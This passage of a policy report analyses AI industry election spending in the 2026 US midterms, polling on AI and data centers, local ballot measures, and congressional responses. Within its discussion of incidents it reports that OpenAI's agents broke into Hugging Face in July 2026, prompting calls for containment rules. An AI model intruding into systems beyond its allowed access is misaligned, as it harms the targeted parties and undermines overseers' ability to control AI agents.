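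Fairshake's high win rate came mostly from backing favorites. Its spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were and got a slightly different total. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, about as many as expected by chance. Roughly half of the $154.5 million White traced went to the losing side.

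The super PACs' success rate in primaries also depends on whether one counts seats or dollars. White's *Election results* lists 88 seats where AI and crypto super PACs had spent money before the general election. They got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their $133.8 million went to the winning side, because they spent heavily in a few of the races they lost.

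The same caution applies to Public First. Ten of its 17 candidates won, compared with 41 of 48 for Leading the Future, but Public First was spending in harder races, and it spent about $3.7 million per candidate to Leading the Future's roughly $1.1 million. Its record looked much better before the general election, when all its candidates except Bores had won their primaries. At that point, Carson was planning to spend in 50 to 60 races.

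### Winners who disagreed with their donors

Money spent in safe seats does little to replace legislators, but it may still buy access. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election results that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". To block a bill, the group needs 41 senators, or a few committee members willing to ask for a narrower definition or a later deadline, and it can look for them among candidates who were sure to win.

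So far, the winning candidates backed by Leading the Future have not reliably supported its positions. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Representative Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the largest beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI could cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids". The group's Democratic arm spent nearly $600,000 on Jimmy Panetta of California, who stayed closer to its position and stressed the need to preserve American innovation.

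Public statements are a poor test of access, though. A donor who wants a clause softened does not need the member to praise AI publicly, and may prefer that he doesn't. McAdams's support for federal guardrails is also compatible with Leading the Future's main demand, that federal rules replace state ones. Votes on preemption in 2027 will be better evidence of the money's influence.

The advertisements rarely committed anyone to a position on AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that before the March primary in Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. A candidate who wins with such advertising knows which group paid for it but has no mandate from voters on AI.

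### Legislators who backed down

If Fear is working, some legislators will have dropped bills or changed votes because of what a super PAC might do to them. The best-documented retreat of 2026, in Louisiana, had another cause. *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (Louisiana Illuminator, 2026) reports that six legislators from both parties confirmed they were shelving seven AI bills. Senator Jay Luneau said he withdrew a bill on AI in health insurance decisions because it might violate Trump's executive order and cost the state federal money. Some of the others said Governor Jeff Landry's office had asked them to pull their bills.

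This is strong evidence because it includes the threat, the bills, and legislators who gave the threat as their reason for shelving them. It also means the threat to broadband grants, which Illinois legislators disregarded, worked in Louisiana, where the governor is a Republican. One of the shelved bills would have limited how chatbots interact with children, a subject the White House had said it would leave alone. But Luneau did not cite election money as a reason, and five other Louisiana lawmakers were still pursuing at least six AI bills.

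Reporters have not documented a comparable case involving an AI super PAC. Illinois was a likely place to find one, because AI and crypto groups put millions of dollars into its Democratic congressional primaries in March 2026, though they "spent big and lost often" (Fortune, 2026). A reporter for Transformer followed up a tip that industry lobbyists were working with legislative leaders to weaken AI bills, but could not confirm a coordinated effort (*AI's next big blue battleground*). That spring the legislature passed the country's first audit requirement for frontier developers almost unanimously. If election money had frightened Illinois legislators, more of them would probably have voted against it.

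Doug Fiefia's case in Utah is similar evidence. The White House pressured him to drop his transparency bill, but he ran for the state Senate while criticizing AI super PAC money, and he won his race in June. An official at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators across the country, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Some legislators may still fear the super PACs.

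Most of the statements about whether legislators fear super PACs come from people with a stake in the matter. Bores said in his concession that the donors had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" and had failed, according to WYSU (2026). Calvin told Politico that Leading the Future entered the New York race as a "genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians did not seem to fear. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser who now works for a progressive advocacy group, thinks members of Congress will be more afraid of voters than of AI money. All three want stricter rules and want legislators to believe that supporting such rules is safe.

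Legislators who fear super PACs have every reason to keep quiet, so the lack of admissions proves little, and their incentives are easier to examine. In the 2026 cycle, Leading the Future ran one large negative campaign over an AI law, against Bores, the best-known sponsor of the best-known bill. Rival donors spent nearly twice as much defending him. A state legislator who co-sponsors an audit bill has a small chance of facing a similar campaign. The chance is larger if she leads the fight for the bill and plans to run for Congress, and she cannot be sure that rival donors would defend her too.

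State legislators who stay in state politics have less protection. A few hundred thousand dollars can decide a primary for a state house seat, and spending on that scale would attract little of the national attention that brought Bores his defenders. Meta's committees finance campaigns of this kind, so any fear of super PACs in 2027 is more likely to appear in state legislatures than in Congress. Leading the Future says it will spend again in the 2028 elections, and Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose the candidates the AI industry supports.

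## Public opinion, AI incidents and a divided industry as opposing forces

Legislators who worry about a super PAC's money also have to consider that voters might punish them for siding with the industry. The Outpacing premise is that the industry's power to block laws grows faster than the opposing pressure. That pressure comes from voters, accidents and rival companies as well as from rival donors. The newer AI companies and their investors multiplied their political spending between 2023 and 2026. Public opinion of AI barely moved in those years, but by 2026 some politicians were changing their positions because of it.

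### What Americans think of AI

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

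| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Public concern about AI rose 14 points in the year after ChatGPT's release and has stayed level since, while the industry's budgets have grown. Outpacing would look right if opposing pressure meant only the share of people who are worried.

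Overall concern has stayed flat, but since 2023 it has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 percent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Trump's embrace of the industry is a likely reason. The shift gives Democrats more reason to act, but it makes it harder to win the Republican votes that any federal safeguard needs.

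The share of adults who thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026.

Using AI more has not made Americans like it more. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on 5,119 adults surveyed in February, found that 49 percent used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, and that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. A month later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found rising use and souring views. If daily use were creating voters who would protect AI companies, concern should have started to fall by now.

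The industry can still cite more favorable polls. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), commissioned by the technology trade group TechNet, 55 percent of 1,978 registered voters were optimistic that AI tools would have a positive impact on their own lives. In Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* that same month, 50 percent of 1,005 voters called AI a good thing for day-to-day life, but only 37 percent called it good for society. Someone who likes a chatbot may still expect AI to do harm, and the questions about society are the ones relevant to regulation.

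In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, NDTV Profit reports. That share is well above Pew's 52 percent, but the difference doesn't prove that opinion grew more negative after June, because Pew offers a middle answer, which 37 percent chose, and midterm voters differ from adults in general.

Support for regulation is broad. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 people in February and March, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 percent said about the right amount and 8 percent said too much. Even among Republicans, 53 percent said it had done too little. Asked who should take the lead, 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent were unsure. Companies that want one national rule can cite that result, but people who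 want the federal government to lead may not want it to stop states from going further.

### How much AI weighs in votes

Callander points out that officials can ignore people whose vote does not depend on an issue, so salience matters more than any of these figures. The polls on salience seem to contradict one another.

Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance early in the year, but it had risen more than any other issue in the previous 12 months. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to pick their top issue from a list of 16. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan of Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports exit poll results.

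| Poll | Task for the voter | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Choose the most important issue, then a second | First for 1 percent, first or second for 4 percent |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Rate AI and data centers as a factor in the vote for Congress | "Crucial" for 23 percent, "major" for another 33 percent |
| Cygnal, November 2026 | Say what drove the vote | 1 percent, the lowest of all options |

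Voters in the exit poll could call any number of factors crucial. The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* reports that nearly nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor. It also says that one firm, SSRS, conducted the poll for a group that included the major television networks and the Associated Press. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the share that NBC reported at over half, but it is probably describing the same interviews, so it does not independently confirm NBC's figure.

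Both kinds of question are useful to a legislator. Suppose 1 percent of voters decide on AI alone, would otherwise split evenly, and all choose the candidate who favors safeguards. They would move the margin by one point, enough to matter only in the closest races. Nobody has measured how many of the 23 percent who called the issue crucial actually switched candidates, but if a tenth did, 2.3 percent of voters would cross over and the margin would move by 4.6 points.

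The nearest attempt to measure whether data centers changed votes is a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among people who opposed local data centers, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. The link between opposing data centers and planning to vote Democratic remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey can't show that data centers changed anyone's vote, because people who had already chosen a Democrat may then have adopted the candidate's view of data centers.

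Other evidence points the opposite way. A *New York Times* and Siena University poll of 1,503 likely voters in September found that 42 percent trusted Republicans to handle data centers and 40 percent trusted Democrats, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted for Republicans.

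The wider swing to the Democrats had more obvious causes. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, driven by frustration with prices and disapproval of his tariffs, immigration policy and military action against Iran. Investment analyst Aidan Yao told Reuters that the election looked more like a referendum on AI, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The exit poll better supports CBS's interpretation. AI probably added to Democratic margins in some places, but Democrats would very likely have won the House without it.

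### The votes on data centers

Voters could express their views on data centers more directly in the local contests. On November 3, localities in ten states held 41 votes on data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). By Mills's count, voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals to help data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments.

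Ohio had 21 of the data center ballot contests. Restrictions won 79 percent of the vote in Sunbury and 87 percent in Perry, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Such margins overstate national opposition to data centers, since measures reach the ballot where residents have already organized. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures.

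National polls also show majorities against local data centers, though smaller ones. Fortune (2025) cited a September 2025 poll in which 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported that opposition rose from 49 percent early in 2026 to 61 percent in the summer. But Gallup had already found seven in ten opposed in May, so some of that increase may come from comparing different pollsters.

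Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to the campaign group Data Center Resistance. The group has an incentive to overstate the ratio, and Mother Jones does not explain how the group calculated it. But even if the true ratio was only 10 to 1, the companies lost almost everywhere despite spending far more.

The money had so little effect partly because a ballot measure avoids most veto points. A company that opposes an audit bill can lobby a committee chair, a legislative leader or a governor, whereas in Perry a company had to persuade a majority of voters. Roughly half the states let citizens put statewide laws on the ballot, so advocates could in principle do the same for frontier safeguards, but Congress has no such procedure. Advocates would also have to explain compliance audits, which are less tangible to voters than a data center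 they can see and hear and that affects their electricity bills.

The measures are less severe than one might expect from the margins. Many apply only to projects above a set size, typically 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or for a limited time such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and WVXU expects most of those in Ohio to go ahead. The National Law Review notes that limits on new construction make existing data centers more valuable. A company that already has sites may therefore end up better off than a rival that arrives later.

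Officials nonetheless changed course. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centers. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants a moratorium on building them. In Ohio, where Senator Jon Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, an internal memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". According to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026), the memo warned that if Husted lost and data centers were blamed, politicians across the country would avoid the next data center.

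Reporters have yet to document a legislator who dropped a bill because of an AI super PAC, but they have reported on a governor who reversed himself as local opposition grew. On data centers, at least, politicians seemed to fear voters more than the industry's money. That counts strongly against Outpacing for data center rules.

### From data centers to frontier safety

Much of the anger concerns things that a frontier safeguard would not change. When the August researchers asked opponents of data centers for their reasons, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. In the September poll, 18 percent cited a general distrust or dislike of AI, and 10 percent cited concerns about its regulation. A legislator could satisfy most of these voters by making data centers pay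 for their own power lines, without proposing audits.

Opinions about AI still spill over somewhat into opinions about data centers. CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose data centers, while those who expect it to help are more open to them. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the same *Newsweek* event that broader anxieties about AI shaped how people saw data centers.

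The elections made it politically acceptable for legislators to be tough on AI companies in general, but did not show which rules voters wanted. Safety advocates have to compete to shape the rules with people who want lower electricity bills, job protection or safer chatbots for children.

### How incidents move legislation

An AI accident can win legislative votes that polls alone do not. It puts the subject in the news, gives evidence to officials who said they wanted it, as Newsom did in 2024, and makes it embarrassing for a company to argue that its voluntary promises are enough. But attention lasts weeks and a law usually takes much longer, so the effect depends on whether someone already has a bill drafted and a way to get it to a vote.

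Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but its provisions on audits and incident reports came largely from a June draft that predated the intrusion. Subramanyam's proposal for containment rules, the Federal Trade Commission's demand for information, the attorneys general's letter to Congress and the voluntary White House accord all came after the intrusion. The House ran out of time before the election, and the FRONTIER Act was still in committee at the end of November.

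OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. Altman had proposed licenses for powerful models in 2023, but a year later the company opposed SB 1047 and instead supported federal bills that put no duty on developers. In calling for mandatory rules, OpenAI moved back towards its 2023 position, though it still wanted the rules to be national, as it had in 2024. It had good reason to want both, since the intrusion had damaged the case for self-regulation and a national law might replace the state ones. Its response to a federal minimum that lets states go further would be a better test of how far it has moved.

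A scandal at Nvidia that autumn had quicker results. On October 29 the *New York Times* reported that US officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer already facing allegations of helping China obtain restricted chips. As Lau and colleagues describe, the Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16 to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centers abroad. A week later it added Megaspeed and six other companies to its list of foreign firms facing export restrictions. Lawmakers reworked several chip bills to fit the annual defense bill, and House leaders of both parties supported adding restrictions.

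Congress could move faster on chips for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the incident was. The chip bills were already written, and the defense bill had to pass by year's end. Republicans could blame China while Democrats blamed Trump, who had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. The Commerce Department had clear legal power over exports, but no agency had similar power over how developers contain their agents. Still, the chip provisions had not become law by the start of December either.

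Companies also respond to incidents with voluntary commitments. Nvidia announced new export compliance measures before Huang testified to Congress, and the AI developers signed the accord after their accidents that summer. These offers may be sincere and useful, but they also give hesitant senators a reason to wait when a binding rule has its best chance of passing.

Illinois legislators passed the strictest state law on outside checks, an audit requirement, without an accident to prompt them. They voted in the spring, before the intrusion. Concern about AI was already high after Anthropic announced its hacking-capable Mythos model, but the votes came from a coalition that had been working on the bill for months.

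In 2026 President Trump asked developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release so that it could evaluate their cyber capabilities. Tusk Ventures' *For AI, the Worm Has Turned* (2026) interprets this mild, voluntary program as a sign that he had noticed how unpopular AI was. The program's focus on hacking suggests that Mythos was at least as important a reason for it.

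### Where the developers disagree

Callander hoped that policymakers could keep the industry from overwhelming politics if its companies competed politically as well as commercially. By 2026 the companies were doing so to some extent, though regulators had done nothing to bring this about. The table shows the positions of three developers and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

| Company | Record on safeguards | Election money |
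|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gave SB 1047 guarded support, endorsed SB 53, and gave Congress a draft bill of its own | Its chief executive and the company fund Public First's network, which wants stricter rules |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047, later backed two California bills on outside assessment, and called for mandatory national rules | Its president and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future |
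| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 as a threat to open models | Runs its own committees for state elections |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Campaigned against SB 1047; the network its founders fund wants national rules that override state laws | Its founders gave $25 million each to Leading the Future |

The companies disagree most about binding laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all promised outside checks in the White House accord, but they have responded differently to state laws. Anthropic was the first large developer to endorse SB 53, while the founders of Andreessen Horowitz fund the network that attacked Bores over New York's law. The companies disagree much less about whether AI should grow. NDTV Profit describes both super PAC networks as unabashed promoters of AI, funded largely by technology money. None of the four firms would gain from a ban on new data centers.

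This division has helped the supporters of safeguards. Anthropic's endorsement made it harder to call SB 53 unworkable, and Public First's money funded a defense of Alex Bores when Leading the Future attacked him. Callander also expected rivals to give policymakers information that a united industry would keep to itself. Anthropic provided some of this information in its 2024 letter by admitting how hard its own safety policy had been to apply, though it used the admission to argue for looser rules.

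The split is fragile, however, because safety advocates' election money depends heavily on Anthropic and people who share its outlook. If the company changed its mind, or decided that it had the rules it wanted, much of that money could disappear within one election cycle. Nick Penniman of Issue One doubts AI companies' sincerity in general and told the *Newsweek* event that they would work with both parties to keep regulation light.

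Division within the industry also seems to matter less than Callander expected. The industry lost most heavily on data centers, where its interests were most united, because residents objected in large numbers and could vote directly on the projects. On frontier safety, where the companies quarreled in public, the resulting laws mainly require disclosures that some of the companies had asked for.

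Employees have divided companies from within. OpenAI staff, for example, protested against Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and the company could not easily replace them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about police and soldiers applies here on a smaller scale. Staff can put pressure on an AI company as long as it needs them, but it may need them less if its own systems take over more of the research.

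### The new Congress

Many of the Democrats who will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 see the election result as a mandate to confront the technology industry. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

In November members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Its chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, and more than two dozen members have joined. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. It cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, but it could shorten the time between an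 accident and a usable draft bill, the period in which the response to the Hugging Face intrusion lost momentum.

Investigations are the new Democratic majority's strongest immediate tool. A law needs 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds override, but a Democratic-led committee can summon an executive without meeting those requirements. Democrats have signaled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, as well as the Nvidia affair, data centers and the White House's ties to the industry. Legislators could use the documents they obtain to learn how often accidents happen and whether companies follow their own safety plans. They now get this information mostly from the companies.

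The same list of targets could draw attention away from safety. Hearings about Huang and Trump will attract more cameras than hearings about model evaluations, and partisan investigations may drive away the Republicans the caucus needs. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published a plan that focuses on frontier risk instead, calling for mandatory incident reports, government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules.

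Democrats also disagree about which committees should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one, to protect their own authority over the subject. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Bills that several committees can claim tend to move slowly, and each chair with a say in a bill is another person companies can lobby to block it.

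### Stricter rules or fading attention

Tusk Ventures, an investment firm, told AI companies in 2026 that the present regulatory environment is "probably the most permissive it will ever be". Its case rests on politicians' fear of losing elections. Voters already dislike AI, before any large wave of job losses, and states run by both parties are passing rules on chatbots, health care and energy costs. A Democratic president elected in 2028 might add federal restrictions. The firm advised companies to assume that donations and attack ads would not be enough to prevent tighter regulation.

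The advice came before the November results, which fit it well. But Tusk Ventures counts every kind of AI rule, and rules on chatbots or power bills can multiply while frontier developers face little more than disclosure requirements. The firm also suggests that startups promote standards only their own products meet. Such rules may become more numerous without becoming stricter for the companies that help write them. Regulation can also loosen, as it did when Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a weaker law.

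The opposite view is that attention will fade. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public concern about a problem follows a cycle in which people discover it with alarm, realize how much a solution would cost, lose interest, and turn to something new. AI is likely to follow this cycle because very few voters name it as their main concern and it must compete with prices for their attention. Local opponents of a data center may also stop campaigning once they have defeated it. By the end of 2027 the presidential campaign will crowd out many other issues.

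AI differs from the problems Downs had in mind in that it keeps producing new events. Each accident, round of layoffs or proposed building can restart the cycle of attention. Penniman thinks AI is only beginning to drive elections, and Brad Carson expects it to be a litmus test for candidates of both parties in 2028. Both want stricter rules and so have an interest in making these predictions, but the rise in AI's salience that Blue Rose Research measured gives the predictions some support.

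Downs also observed that the agencies and programs people create while attention is high usually outlast it. An incident-reporting office that opened in 2027 would still collect reports in 2029, whether or not voters still cared. Supporters of safeguards therefore have a reason to hurry even if public concern will return, because a law passed at the peak stays in force after attention fades. The industry's lobbyists can make the same calculation, and the Senate's 60-vote rule and a sympathetic president help them until at least January 2029.
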